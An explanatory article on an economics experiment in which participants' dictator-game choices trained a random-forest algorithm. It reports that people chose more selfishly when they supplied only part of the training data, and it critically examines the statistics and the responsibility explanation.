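# Do people train an AI more selfishly when many others train it too? The pivotality experiment of Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval

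## How did the experiment let people train an AI, alone or with others?

The economists Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval found in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022) that people whose choices train an AI algorithm choose more selfishly when other people's choices train it too. In their experiment, participants who supplied all of the training data took the selfish option in 66% of the decisions that set their interests against another person's. Participants who supplied half or one hundredth of the data did so in about 80% of these decisions.

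Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples, which usually come from many people. A shop's recommendation system, for instance, uses the purchases of all its customers, so each customer supplies only a tiny share of the data. The experiment tests whether knowing this changes the examples people provide. If each contributor behaves a little worse because one contribution hardly matters, the whole set of examples gets worse.

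Pivotality means how far one person's choice decides an outcome. It is complete for a committee member who breaks a tie and very low for one voter among millions. In the experiment, a person's pivotality is their share of an algorithm's training data. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less responsible when several people bring about an outcome together. Someone who sees a stranger collapse may feel less bound to call an ambulance in a crowded station than in an empty one. An experimenter can set pivotality directly, but has to ask people how responsible they feel or infer it from their behaviour.

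In a dictator game, one person (the dictator) chooses how to divide money with another (the receiver), who has no say. A dictator with ten euros might keep all ten or hand over three. Since the receiver cannot retaliate, economists use the game to measure how much people care about someone else's payoff.

Training on human feedback means adjusting an AI model using people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. A rater might mark the better of two chatbot answers, which helps developers make similar answers more likely. The experiment's algorithm learned from choices about money instead, with no chatbots or raters involved. In both cases, many people's choices can shape one system.

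The study circulated as a working paper in 2021. All figures below come from the version that the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Frankfurt issued in January 2022. The *European Economic Review* published the article under a new title, as Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, and its abstract gives the same main finding and explanation. In an earlier abstract, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) had also reported that people divided money more equally once their data affected only others. The 2022 and 2025 abstracts omit this claim, and the January 2022 version reports no significant difference between people who alone trained an algorithm for another pair and people who alone trained one for their own.

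### The games

Participants began each session by searching five blocks of zeros and ones for a particular sequence, at roughly 90 seconds a block. They earned 1,200 points for finishing (100 points were worth one euro). Klockmann and colleagues wanted people to feel they had earned their money, but also to start with equal amounts. Since everyone had done the same work and chance decided who became a dictator, it makes sense to call dictators selfish if they gained at the receiver's expense.

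The experimenters then paired participants anonymously and at random, with one dictator and one receiver in each pair. Pairs and roles stayed the same throughout. In each of 30 periods, the dictator played a different game, choosing between two divisions, X and Y. Option X never gives the dictator less than Y does, so the paper calls X the selfish option and Y the altruistic one, though the instructions used only the letters.

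In one of the games, X gives the dictator 640 points and the receiver 410, while Y gives the dictator 560 and the receiver 790. By choosing X, the dictator gains 80 points (80 cents) and the receiver loses 380 (3.80 euros). The dictator is 230 points ahead under X and 230 behind under Y, so the size of the gap is no reason to prefer either. A dictator who wants the highest combined total picks Y, which gives the pair 1,350 points instead of 1,050.

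For each point the dictator gives up, the receiver gains between a third of a point and 9.5 points, depending on the game. In ten games the dictator gets more than the receiver under either option, in another ten the dictator gets less under either option, and in the remaining ten the dictator's choice determines who gets more.

Eighteen of the 30 games are conflict games, in which X is better for the dictator and Y is better for the receiver. In six others, X is better for both people. In three more, the choice doesn't affect how much the receiver gets, and in the last three it doesn't affect how much the dictator gets. An entirely considerate dictator could therefore pick X in nine games without hurting the receiver, so the share of X choices in the conflict games measures selfishness better than the share in all 30.

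At the end of this stage, a random draw picked one of the 30 decisions, and both members of the pair received the amounts the dictator had chosen in it. Any game could be the one drawn, so dictators had reason to take each one seriously. To discourage rushing, the "Next" button did not appear until five seconds after the dictator selected an option.

### The algorithm and period 31

In period 31, the trained algorithm chose between a new pair of options in place of the dictator. Participants were paid for this choice as well as for one decision drawn from the first 30 periods, so it was worth about half of a participant's total earnings. Everyone knew this before the first game. Participants also had to answer control questions correctly before they could continue, including ones about where the algorithm's data came from and which pair it would decide for.

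The algorithm was a random forest, a standard method for sorting cases into categories. It is built from decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. For example, the first question might be whether the receiver gets more than 500 points under Y, and the next whether the dictator would lose more than 100 by choosing Y. The series ends in "X" or "Y". The computer searches the training data for the questions that best separate the games in which people chose X from those in which they chose Y.

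A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in the data, so the forest used ten. Each tree was trained on a random selection of the choices. Each branching could use only about three of eight numbers: the four payoffs, plus the sum and the difference of the payoffs within each option. The forest then predicted the option that most of its trees predicted. To test this method, Klockmann and colleagues trained a forest on 24 of each dictator's 30 choices and had it predict the other six. It was right 84% of the time on average.

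The options for period 31 came from a set of six that no dictator had faced before. In three of them, X is better for both people, so selfish training could not harm the receiver there. In the other three, Y gives the receiver 220 points more than X and the dictator 320 points less. From the instructions, dictators knew only that the options would be of the same type as the earlier ones.

Before learning what the algorithm had chosen, dictators in three of the four treatments guessed what an algorithm would choose if it had learned only from the other dictators whose data affected their own payoff. They guessed for four pairs of options, one of them the actual period 31 pair, and earned 100 points for each correct guess. Dictators in Full Pivotality did not make these guesses, since nobody else's data affected them.

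A final questionnaire covered age, gender, studies, school grades and weekly spending, along with familiarity with AI and confidence in it. Dictators also rated how satisfied they were with the algorithm's choice and how well it matched their own preferences. The paper lists no question about how responsible they felt.

### Four treatments

Each dictator took part in one of four versions of the experiment, called treatments. All four used the same games and the same type of algorithm. They differed in where the training data came from and whose payoffs the algorithm decided.

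| Treatment | Dictator's share of the training data | Whose payoffs the algorithm decides | Does the dictator's own period 31 payoff depend on the dictator's training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 100% | The dictator's own pair | Yes, entirely |
| Shared Pivotality | 50% | The dictator's own pair and one earlier pair | Yes, in part |
| No Pivotality | 1% | The dictator's own pair | Hardly at all |
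| Full Pivotality-Others | 100% | A different pair in the same session | No |

In Full Pivotality, the algorithm learns only from the dictator's 30 choices and predicts what this dictator would have done in period 31. Few real systems learn from a single person, and Klockmann and colleagues present it as a "what if" baseline for the other treatments.

In the No Pivotality treatment, the experimenters pooled the dictator's 30 choices with 30 from each of 99 earlier dictators, for a total of 3,000. They told participants that each person's choices carried a weight of 1%, so each dictator still had a small influence despite the treatment's name. This treatment most resembles ordinary machine learning.

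In Shared Pivotality, only two dictators train the algorithm, the current one and one from an earlier session. The algorithm's choice sets the period 31 payoffs of the current pair, and the earlier pair receives an extra payment worth half of the chosen option. The treatment therefore halves the dictator's share of the data and also gives the dictator some influence over the payoffs of two strangers.

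No Pivotality has a similar complication. A dictator with 1% of the data loses nearly all influence over the algorithm and nearly all the money to be made by training it selfishly, and either loss might change behaviour. Full Pivotality-Others separates these effects. The dictator alone trains an algorithm that decides for a different pair, while another dictator's choices train the algorithm for the dictator's own pair. The dictator therefore has full influence over an algorithm but gains no money from training it. If these dictators chose much as those in Full Pivotality did, the missing money could not be what made people selfish in No Pivotality, but if they chose as those in No Pivotality did, money would be the likelier explanation.

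In every treatment, the dictator's direct choices still paid out in the dictator's own pair. In the game with (640, 410) and (560, 790), picking X exposed the receiver to a one-in-30 chance of losing 380 points, an expected loss of about 13 points, whether the dictator supplied all of the training data or 1% of it. The treatments reduced only the choice's effect on the algorithm. Because each choice both divided real money and served as training data, a dictator could not treat the receiver well while giving the algorithm selfish examples.

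### Participants and procedures

The experiment ran online because of the pandemic, from July to September 2020. Participants were students from the regular subject pool of the Frankfurt Laboratory for Experimental Economic Research. They were 24.7 years old on average, about 60% were women, and economics was the most common field of study. A session took about 45 minutes, and participants earned 14.25 euros on average.

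Klockmann and colleagues preregistered the project, its sample size and its hypotheses in a public registry in July 2020. They aimed for 30 dictators per treatment, which by their calculation gave an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest difference. They used two pilot sessions in June to help set the payoffs and left the pilot data out of the analysis.

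The researchers recruited 154 dictators and included 127 in the analysis: 34 in Full Pivotality, 29 in No Pivotality, 34 in Shared Pivotality and 30 in Full Pivotality-Others. The 27 they left out were all in Shared Pivotality. The researchers had preregistered 60 dictators for that treatment and collected 61, for reasons related to a companion experiment on future generations (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022, *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*), but they kept only the 34 who took part during the same period as the other groups. This is a sensible way to keep the groups comparable, but the tables do not show whether including all 61 would have given the same result.

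### The three conjectures

A dictator who cared only about their own money would choose X every time, in every treatment, so any difference between treatments must come from people who give some weight to the receiver. The researchers measured this weight by the share of X choices and by two estimated numbers, alpha and beta. Alpha is the weight a dictator puts on the receiver's payoff when the dictator has less than the receiver, and beta is the weight when the dictator has more.

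All three conjectures predict that, compared with Full Pivotality, participants will choose X more often in games where Y would give the receiver more, and alpha and beta will be lower.

1. Dictators in No Pivotality choose more selfishly than dictators in Full Pivotality.
2. Dictators in Shared Pivotality choose more selfishly than dictators in Full Pivotality.
3. Dictators in Full Pivotality-Others choose more selfishly than dictators in Full Pivotality.

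Klockmann and colleagues had two reasons for the first conjecture. A dictator who supplies only a small share of the data can excuse a selfish choice by thinking that the algorithm will do the same thing regardless. Each choice also brings a smaller future payoff through the algorithm, and dictators might take more now to make up for it. The second conjecture was less certain, because concern for the additional pair could have made dictators more generous. The researchers expected this concern to have little influence, because effects on another pair had not changed people's choices in the companion experiment.

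The third conjecture rests only on the lost future payoff, and its reasoning is weaker than it looks. In Full Pivotality, a choice counts twice for both the dictator and the receiver, once directly and once through the algorithm. Doubling both payoffs does not change which option a dictator prefers, and the researchers rely on this when they estimate alpha and beta. The lost payoff would make people more selfish only if dictators had something like an income target, so that they took more from the receiver in the first 30 games when training the algorithm no longer earned them anything.

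## How much more selfish did the choices become?

Dictators chose significantly more selfishly in No Pivotality and Shared Pivotality than in Full Pivotality, as the first two conjectures predicted. The third conjecture did not hold, because choices in Full Pivotality-Others were not significantly more selfish than in Full Pivotality. Klockmann and colleagues calculated each dictator's share of X choices, averaged the shares within each treatment, and compared each average with the one for Full Pivotality.

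| Treatment | Dictators | X in all 30 games | p-value | X in the 18 conflict games | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 70.3% | | 66.0% | |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 80.3% | 0.019 |
| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 77.3% | 0.045 | 80.1% | 0.010 |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 70.9% | 0.883 | 68.5% | 0.693 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the treatments made no difference to behaviour. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

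### Where the extra selfish choices came from

In the conflict games, the average dictator chose X about 12 times out of 18 in Full Pivotality and between 14 and 15 times in No Pivotality and Shared Pivotality. In the other 12 games, the averages hardly differed, at 9.2 choices of X in Full Pivotality, 9.3 in No Pivotality and 8.8 in Shared Pivotality. So the increase came from games in which a gain for the dictator meant a loss for the receiver. Careless random clicking would have pulled the share of X in the conflict games towards 50%, but the share moved further away.

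The sums were small. In the conflict games, Y gives the receiver about 3 euros more than X on average. Only one of the 30 decisions was paid out, so two and a half extra selfish choices cost a receiver roughly 25 cents on average, not counting any effect through the algorithm.

Dictators also became less willing to enlarge the combined total. In the 15 games where Y gives the pair more points than X, dictators chose X 48.6% of the time in Full Pivotality, 63.9% in No Pivotality (p = 0.027) and 62.2% in Shared Pivotality (p = 0.028). In the 12 games where X gives the larger total, they chose X about 95% of the time in every treatment, with no significant differences between treatments. Klockmann and colleagues, who call the option with the larger total efficient, write that selfish choices rose in No Pivotality "regardless of whether option Y was efficient or not". Their appendix contradicts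 this, since the share of selfish choices where X was efficient was 96.3% in both Full Pivotality and No Pivotality.

Whether the dictator was ahead of or behind the receiver mattered less. In the ten games where the dictator gets more than the receiver under either option, the share of X rose from 57.9% in Full Pivotality to 68.6% in No Pivotality and 67.7% in Shared Pivotality. In the ten where the dictator gets less under either option, it rose from 79.4% in Full Pivotality to 87.9% in No Pivotality and 82.7% in Shared Pivotality. These comparisons are noisy because each group has so few games, and only the rise from 79.4% to 87.9% is significant.

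No Pivotality and Shared Pivotality produced similar choices, which is odd if those choices depend on influence over the algorithm. A dictator in Shared Pivotality supplies fifty times as large a share of the data as a dictator in No Pivotality, but tests found no significant difference in how often the two groups chose X (p above 0.58). Losing the first half of one's influence may account for the whole increase in selfishness, but the groups are too small to be confident of this. The published standard errors allow for a true difference of up to about 9 percentage points in either direction in the conflict games.

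### What the choices imply about preferences

A share of X choices doesn't show how much a dictator would give up to help the receiver. To estimate this, Klockmann and colleagues used a utility function, a formula that scores each option by how much the dictator values it:

utility = (1 − w) × dictator's payoff + w × receiver's payoff

The weight w is alpha when the dictator is behind and beta when the dictator is ahead. (The note under the paper's table of estimates swaps these two descriptions, but the formula in the paper's text clearly defines them this way.) A weight of 0 describes someone who cares only about their own money, and 0.5 describes someone who cares equally about both payoffs. A negative weight means the dictator would rather the receiver got less.

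People don't follow such a formula exactly, so the model makes the better-scoring option more likely instead of certain:

probability of X = e^(σ × utility of X) / (e^(σ × utility of X) + e^(σ × utility of Y))

When σ is near zero, choices are close to coin tosses, and when it is large, dictators almost always pick the option with the higher score. For each treatment, the researchers found the values of alpha, beta and σ that made the observed choices most probable. Each pair of alpha and beta estimates therefore describes a typical dictator, not any actual person.

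The table gives the estimates and the scores they imply for the game described earlier, in which X pays (640, 410) and Y pays (560, 790).

| Treatment | Alpha | Beta | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 0.082 | 0.394 | 549 | 579 |
| No Pivotality | −0.050 | 0.253 | 582 | 549 |
| Shared Pivotality | −0.047 | 0.246 | 583 | 549 |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 0.054 | 0.382 | 552 | 572 |

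The dictator is ahead under X, so beta applies. With the Full Pivotality estimate, X scores 0.606 × 640 + 0.394 × 410, or about 549. The dictator is behind under Y, so alpha applies, and Y scores 0.918 × 560 + 0.082 × 790, or about 579, so the typical dictator in Full Pivotality prefers Y. With the No Pivotality estimates, X scores about 582 and Y about 549, so the typical dictator chooses X, which gives the dictator 80 cents more and the receiver 3.80 euros less than Y.

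This game shows the change most clearly. The estimates imply that the typical dictator's preferred option flips between treatments in only two of the 18 conflict games, this one and the choice between (940, 150) and (800, 510). In the rest, the typical dictator either picks Y in both treatments because it costs little relative to what the recipient gains, or rejects it in both because it costs too much. Two flips is close to the two and a half extra selfish choices that dictators actually made.

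Beta determines how much the receiver must gain before a dictator who stays ahead under both options will give up a point. The receiver has to gain at least 1.5 points with the Full Pivotality estimate, and about twice as much, 3 points, with the No Pivotality and Shared Pivotality estimates.

In every treatment, dictators cared much less about the receiver when they were behind. Even in Full Pivotality, alpha implies that a dictator who was behind would give up a point only if the receiver gained 11, and no game offered more than 9.5. The negative alphas in No Pivotality and Shared Pivotality suggest slight envy, but neither is clearly different from zero.

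Alpha is lower in No Pivotality than in Full Pivotality (p = 0.040), while the difference between Shared Pivotality and Full Pivotality narrowly misses significance (p = 0.056). For beta, the p-values are 0.050 for No Pivotality and 0.020 for Shared Pivotality. Neither estimate differs significantly between Full Pivotality-Others and Full Pivotality (p = 0.676 for alpha and 0.850 for beta). These estimates come from the same choices as the percentages, so they don't independently confirm the effect.

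### How firm are the numbers?

A gap of 14 percentage points means more if people within a treatment behave alike. Researchers often account for this by dividing the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. The paper doesn't do this, but it reports the standard errors and group sizes needed for the calculation. In the conflict games, both gaps are about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Over all 30 games, they are about 0.6 for No Pivotality and 0.5 for Shared Pivotality. By the usual convention, these are medium-sized effects.

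The estimates are also imprecise. The same standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3 to 26 points for the No Pivotality gap in the conflict games and 3 to 25 for the Shared Pivotality gap, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. For Full Pivotality-Others, the interval runs from about 10 points less selfish than Full Pivotality to 15 points more.

The experiment was less sensitive than its planners intended. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports a companion experiment with the same games and the same target of 30 dictators per treatment. It puts the medium-sized effect the researchers wanted to detect at about 7 percentage points. The calculation for both experiments assumed that choices followed a binomial distribution, like repeated tosses of a weighted coin. If all dictators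 in a treatment had each tossed the same coin 30 times, their shares of X would have had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The actual standard deviation was about 17 points in Full Pivotality and 13 in No Pivotality, because some people are consistently more generous than others.

With that much variation, groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.7 of a standard deviation, or 10 to 11 points over all 30 games. A true gap of 7 points would have had about an even chance of reaching significance.

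Statistically significant estimates from small samples also tend to be too large. In the conflict games, the gap between Full Pivotality and No Pivotality had to reach about 12 points to be significant. If the true gap were 8 points, every significant result in that direction would overstate it by at least half. The observed gap of 14 points may therefore be too high, even if the effect is real.

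Another reason to expect a smaller effect is that both gaps depend on the same 34 Full Pivotality dictators. If these dictators were unusually generous, both gaps would be too large. The companion experiment allows a partial check because it used the same 34 dictators as its baseline and added two groups who also trained their own pair's algorithm alone, though their choices later supplied half of the data for another pair's algorithm. Klockmann and colleagues report that the two added groups chose X in 71.1% and 73.0% of all games, and in 68.3% and 73.0% of the conflict games.

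So the 70.3% in Full Pivotality was not a chance result, but its 66.0% in the conflict games is the lowest of the comparable figures. The average across Full Pivotality, Full Pivotality-Others and the two companion groups is about 69%. No Pivotality and Shared Pivotality are about 11 points more selfish than that average, compared with 14 points more selfish than Full Pivotality alone. The average is only a rough guide because dictators in the 73.0% group also earned extra money from the later pair's algorithm, which could have made them more selfish.

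Multiple testing weakens some of the results too, because each additional comparison makes it more likely that a chance difference will look significant. The pivotality paper makes three comparisons on each of four main measures and reports no correction, although the same researchers corrected their companion results. One of the methods they used there, Holm-Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. After this correction for the three comparisons on each measure, the results remain significant in the conflict games, which are the fairest test of the conjectures, with p-values of 0.038 for No Pivotality and 0.030 for Shared Pivotality. Over all 30 games the p-values rise to 0.075 and 0.090, and those for alpha and beta rise to between 0.06 and 0.12.

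The groups also differed in their share of economics students, who made up 34% of participants in Full Pivotality, 48% in No Pivotality and 50% in Shared Pivotality, counting dictators and receivers together. This matters because economics students chose X more often. When the researchers pooled the treatments in the companion data, studying economics was the only personal characteristic with a significant effect.

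Klockmann and colleagues therefore ran regressions that hold gender, age, semester and whether someone studied economics constant. With these controls, the gap over all 30 games shrank from 8.9 to 6.5 points in No Pivotality and from 7.0 to 5.9 in Shared Pivotality. Both gaps remain significant at the 10% level but no longer at 5%. The paper reports no such regression for the conflict games, where the original gaps were about 14 points. The mix of students explains part of the difference over all games, though probably not most of it.

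The Shared Pivotality result is also uncertain because the analysis covers only 34 of the 61 dictators. The total of 61 matches the combined 30 and 31 pairs in two companion treatments, where extra pay depended on a later pair's algorithm. The researchers probably recruited that many dictators so that they could pay the earlier pairs, which is an innocent reason for the surplus. Still, the p-value of 0.045 over all games could easily rise above 0.05 if the other 27 dictators were included.

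The finding that people became more selfish is better supported than any particular figure for how much. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, so they did not choose the direction of the effect afterwards. Nobody dropped out, so the result cannot be due to one treatment losing more of its impatient participants, which can happen in online experiments. The two treatments that reduced a dictator's share of the data also moved behaviour in the same direction by almost the same amount. These two comparisons are not independent, because they share a baseline, but participants in both treatments were also about 12 points more selfish in the conflict games than those in Full Pivotality-Others, and each of these gaps is more than twice its standard error.

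No direct replication appears to exist. The economics index IDEAS lists one work that cites the 2025 article by Klockmann and colleagues, a study by Gambacorta, Jappelli and Oliviero of how Italian households use generative AI. The companion experiment isn't a replication either, because it drew on the same student pool in the same summer and none of its treatments reduced a dictator's share of the data used to train their own pair's algorithm.

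## Was it a weaker sense of responsibility that changed behaviour?

A dictator with a smaller share of the training data has less money to earn through the algorithm and less influence over it. The extra selfishness could come from the lost money (the incentive explanation) or from feeling less answerable for the outcome (the responsibility explanation). Klockmann and colleagues describe the excuse in the second case as "if I don't do it, someone else will".

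To argue that a weaker sense of responsibility changed behaviour, Klockmann and colleagues rule out money as the cause. If lost money had made people selfish, dictators in Full Pivotality-Others should have been about as selfish as those in No Pivotality. Instead, they chose much like dictators in Full Pivotality, who also had sole control over an algorithm. The researchers conclude that control mattered and money did not, and that losing control weakened the feeling of responsibility. They had predicted the opposite in their third conjecture.

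### How much does the missing difference rule out?

The claim that money did not matter is the weak step in the argument. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Full Pivotality-Others and Full Pivotality reaches +15 points in the conflict games and runs from about −7 to +9 over all 30 games. The main result is the gap between No Pivotality and Full Pivotality, which is 14 points in the conflict games and 9 over all 30. On this comparison alone, an incentive effect could account for nearly all of it.

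Comparing Full Pivotality-Others directly with No Pivotality is more informative, though the paper does not report this comparison. Training earns the dictator almost nothing in either treatment, so money cannot explain the 12-point gap between them in the conflict games (95% interval roughly 1 to 23) or the 8-point gap over all games (1 to 16). Both intervals only just exclude zero, but they are some evidence of a difference, whereas the original argument relies on not finding one.

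These two treatments differ in more than control, however. In Full Pivotality-Others, the algorithm's choice affects two strangers, so a dictator who cares about strangers can train it considerately without losing any period 31 money. In 12 of the 18 conflict games, Y also gives a pair the larger total. Kindness to the other pair could therefore have offset and hidden an incentive effect.

Klockmann and colleagues answer that adding consequences for another pair did not change dictators' choices in their companion experiment. In the abstract of their 2025 article, they accordingly rule out both incentives and "externalities", the economists' word for effects on outsiders. Their answer is reasonable, but it also rests on finding no difference between small groups.

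### Why smaller stakes should not make people selfish

The better argument against the incentive explanation is that multiplying both people's stakes by the same factor does not change which option has the higher utility under the paper's linear utility function. In the game with (640, 410) and (560, 790), the receiver gains 4.75 points for each point the dictator gives up, whether the algorithm doubles the stakes, as in Full Pivotality, or adds only about 1%, as in No Pivotality.

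Smaller stakes could still make choices noisier. In the paper's choice model, σ multiplies the utilities, so halving the payoffs has the same effect as halving σ. The paper does not report σ, but with the Full Pivotality weights and a σ of 0.02, the model gives a 65% share of X in the conflict games, close to the actual 66%. Halving σ lowers the share to 62%, whereas the dictators in No Pivotality chose X 80% of the time. Less noise would not explain the 80% either, because a dictator with those weights and no noise at all would choose X in 13 of the 18 games, or 72%.

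The incentive explanation therefore works only if dictators had something like an income target and expected to earn less in period 31. It isn't clear that they expected this. When Klockmann and colleagues asked dictators in No Pivotality what an algorithm trained only by the other 99 people would do in three test games, 72% expected it to choose X in at least two. Most of them seem to have thought the algorithm would favour the dictator without their help.

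### Is there a threshold?

The similar results in Shared Pivotality and No Pivotality may mean that having any other contributor gives people enough of an excuse to be selfish, however much influence they keep. If selfishness had instead risen in proportion to the share of training data that dictators no longer supplied, those in Shared Pivotality would have chosen X in about 73% of the conflict games, but they chose it in 80%.

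That 7-point excess is suggestive, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 15 points. Over all 30 games, the excess is only 2 or 3 points. A gradual effect remains possible. Because there was no treatment between 50% and 100%, we can't tell where a threshold would lie.

Concern for the additional pair may have restrained the dictators, in which case sharing the training had a larger effect than the figures show. If the dictators ignored the pair, the figures need no adjustment.

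A dictator's share of the data also differs from their chance of changing the outcome. With 1% of the data, a dictator can change the algorithm's decision only when the other 99 people leave it almost evenly balanced. With half, a dictator can change it much more often, but not when the other dictator's choices favour the same option. The instructions gave participants only the percentages, and the researchers did not ask how much influence participants thought they had.

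### An explanation without a measurement

In their conclusion, Klockmann and colleagues define individual responsibility as "the power on the own or others' fate". The treatments certainly changed that power. Their larger claim is that dictators felt less responsible and therefore behaved worse, but they did not measure how responsible the dictators felt.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval could have asked participants how responsible they felt. *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness* (Izzidien and Stillwell, 2021) reviews research on fairness, including an experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt (2000) that asked participants how far they considered it their responsibility to share money fairly. It also describes an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) that judged responsibility indirectly, from whom people punished for a decision.

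Without such a measure, other motives could also explain the choices. A dictator who trains an algorithm alone produces something like a copy of their own conduct. In Full Pivotality, the results screen told both members of the pair that the algorithm's choice came from this dictator's decisions. Some dictators may have been embarrassed to have a machine display their stinginess, even anonymously. Mixing in other people's data would remove that embarrassment even if dictators felt just as responsible for the receiver.

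The effect may also arise because people are less selfish than usual when they are an algorithm's only trainer, rather than more selfish than usual when they train it with others. Klockmann and colleagues note that the positive alpha and beta in Full Pivotality and Full Pivotality-Others differ from what researchers usually observe. The experiment had no treatment without an algorithm, so it cannot show which behaviour is ordinary.

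Klockmann and colleagues also discuss the possibility that dictators expected the algorithm to be more reliable in some treatments than in others. The algorithm learned from 3,000 examples in No Pivotality and 30 in Full Pivotality. On choices kept out of its training data, it was 86% accurate in No Pivotality, 84% in Full Pivotality, 81% in Full Pivotality-Others and 77% in Shared Pivotality. The researchers judge that noise did not differ between treatments, but concede that they should have asked dictators beforehand how noisy they expected the algorithm to be. Instead, they cite the final questionnaire, in which dictators' satisfaction with the algorithm's choice and their ratings of how well it matched their preferences did not differ significantly between treatments.

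Dictators gave these ratings after seeing the result, so the ratings are weak evidence of what they had expected. They may be weak evidence of accuracy too. In Full Pivotality-Others, the algorithm that decided for a dictator's pair had learned nothing from that dictator, yet these dictators did not rate the match significantly lower. People may just have been reporting whether they liked the outcome.

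### What dictators expected of others

The dictators' guesses about the algorithm provide another test of the responsibility explanation. Klockmann and colleagues counted how many times out of three each dictator expected an algorithm trained by others to choose X, and compared this count with the dictator's own share of X choices over all 30 games. The table shows how much higher that share was, on average, for each additional X a dictator expected.

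| Treatment | Increase in own share of X | 95% interval | Dictators expecting 0, 1, 2 and 3 choices of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Pivotality | 5.3 points | −1 to 12 | 2, 6, 17, 4 |
| Shared Pivotality | 7.6 points | 2 to 13 | 0, 9, 21, 4 |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 13.5 points | 6 to 21 | 2, 8, 20, 0 |

Klockmann and colleagues infer that people with power over others' payoffs justify selfishness by expecting it of others, while people without that power need no such justification. This would fit the responsibility explanation well, but the inference rests on a significant slope in one group and a non-significant slope in another, which does not show that the slopes differ. The 8-point difference between Full Pivotality-Others and No Pivotality has a standard error of about 5 points (p ≈ 0.10), and the other two differences are smaller and less certain.

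The slope in Full Pivotality-Others also depends on very few people at the extremes. According to the paper, a dictator there who expected three choices of X chose X over 80% more often than one who expected none. But no dictator in that treatment expected three, and only two expected none, so the comparison extends a fitted line beyond the data.

Dictators' choices could also have influenced their guesses, rather than the reverse. They guessed after making their own 30 choices, and someone who has just chosen X most of the time may assume that others would too. This projection could produce the observed pattern. In Full Pivotality-Others and Shared Pivotality, dictators guessed about one stranger and had little besides their own behaviour to base the guess on. In No Pivotality, they guessed about 99 people and may have relied more on a general view of human nature.

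### Bystanders, mice and excuses

Klockmann and colleagues trace the excuse to the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who wrote in 1968 about bystanders and the diffusion of responsibility. In a typical bystander experiment, researchers stage an emergency, such as an injury to the experimenter, and watch whether people help when others are present.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) point out in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* that people may fail to help for reasons besides weaker responsibility, such as taking the inaction of others as a sign that nothing is wrong or hoping that someone more capable will step in. In the first 30 games, the dictators in No Pivotality could not hope for someone else to step in, because nobody else could give their receiver money.

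Falk and colleagues removed these complications with an unpleasant choice. They offered 124 people 10 euros each for agreeing to the killing of a healthy mouse, and 46.0% agreed. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In the groups, 58.6% agreed (p = 0.04) and no mouse survived. (These were surplus laboratory mice, which would all have died without the experiment.)

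A second experiment replaced the mice with a 15-euro donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept 10 euros instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish member was enough to destroy the whole group's donation, 58.3% kept the money (p = 0.004). When the groups decided again after learning that someone had destroyed the donation, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, but it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

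These effects are about as large as the one in the AI experiment, but they are easier to explain. Suppose someone minds the death of the mice as much as losing 30 euros. Deciding alone, this person refuses the 10 euros. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven members refuse too. If the chance of that is below one in three, refusing is worth less than 10 euros, and the person takes the money. More generally, if p is the chance that everyone else refuses and c is the moral cost of the deaths as a multiple of the 10 euros, a person who weighs consequences takes the money when

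c ≤ 1 / p

This can happen even if people feel just as responsible, because they have less reason to make a sacrifice that will probably achieve nothing. Participants' choices fit this reasoning, since those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to agree to the killing (a rank correlation of −0.54).

Here too, people might have adjusted their beliefs to excuse their choices. As a partial check, Falk and colleagues paid 87 outside observers to estimate how likely a member of a charity group was to be pivotal. The observers' average estimate was close to the participants' own, which is evidence against widespread self-serving distortion, although some individuals may still have projected their own choices onto others. Klockmann and colleagues had no outside observers.

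In the AI experiment, by contrast, the direct payments did not depend on the dictator's share of the data, so the direct costs and benefits of generosity stayed the same. The mouse experiment therefore supports the claim that people behave worse in groups, but not that they do so because they feel less responsible.

Some dictator games come closer. Izzidien and Stillwell summarise an experiment by Cryder and Loewenstein (2012), in which 80 people either had sole responsibility for a receiver or potentially shared it with other dictators. Sole responsibility tripled the chances of giving.

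An excuse can also make people less generous when they aren't in a group. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber used a dictator game with two options and let people leave the link between their action and its result uncertain, either to themselves or to the person affected. People became significantly less generous. In one version, they could click a button to ignore what a choice would do to the other person's payoff, and many did. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this with a double-blind experiment. A person who cared only about outcomes would have wanted the information, so some of the generosity in ordinary dictator games seems to depend on the lack of an excuse.

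Dictators in No Pivotality always saw exactly what the receiver would lose, so they had an excuse to feel less responsible only for the algorithm's decision in period 31. The responsibility explanation therefore works only if that feeling also made them less considerate when their own choice took money directly from someone else. This is possible, since each choice both trained the algorithm and set the receiver's payoff, but neither the wiggle-room experiments nor the mouse experiments tested it.

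### Why voting can work the other way

Less influence does not always make people more selfish. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) argue in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* that the option voters consider morally better is more likely to win a large election than a small one, and report experimental evidence consistent with this.

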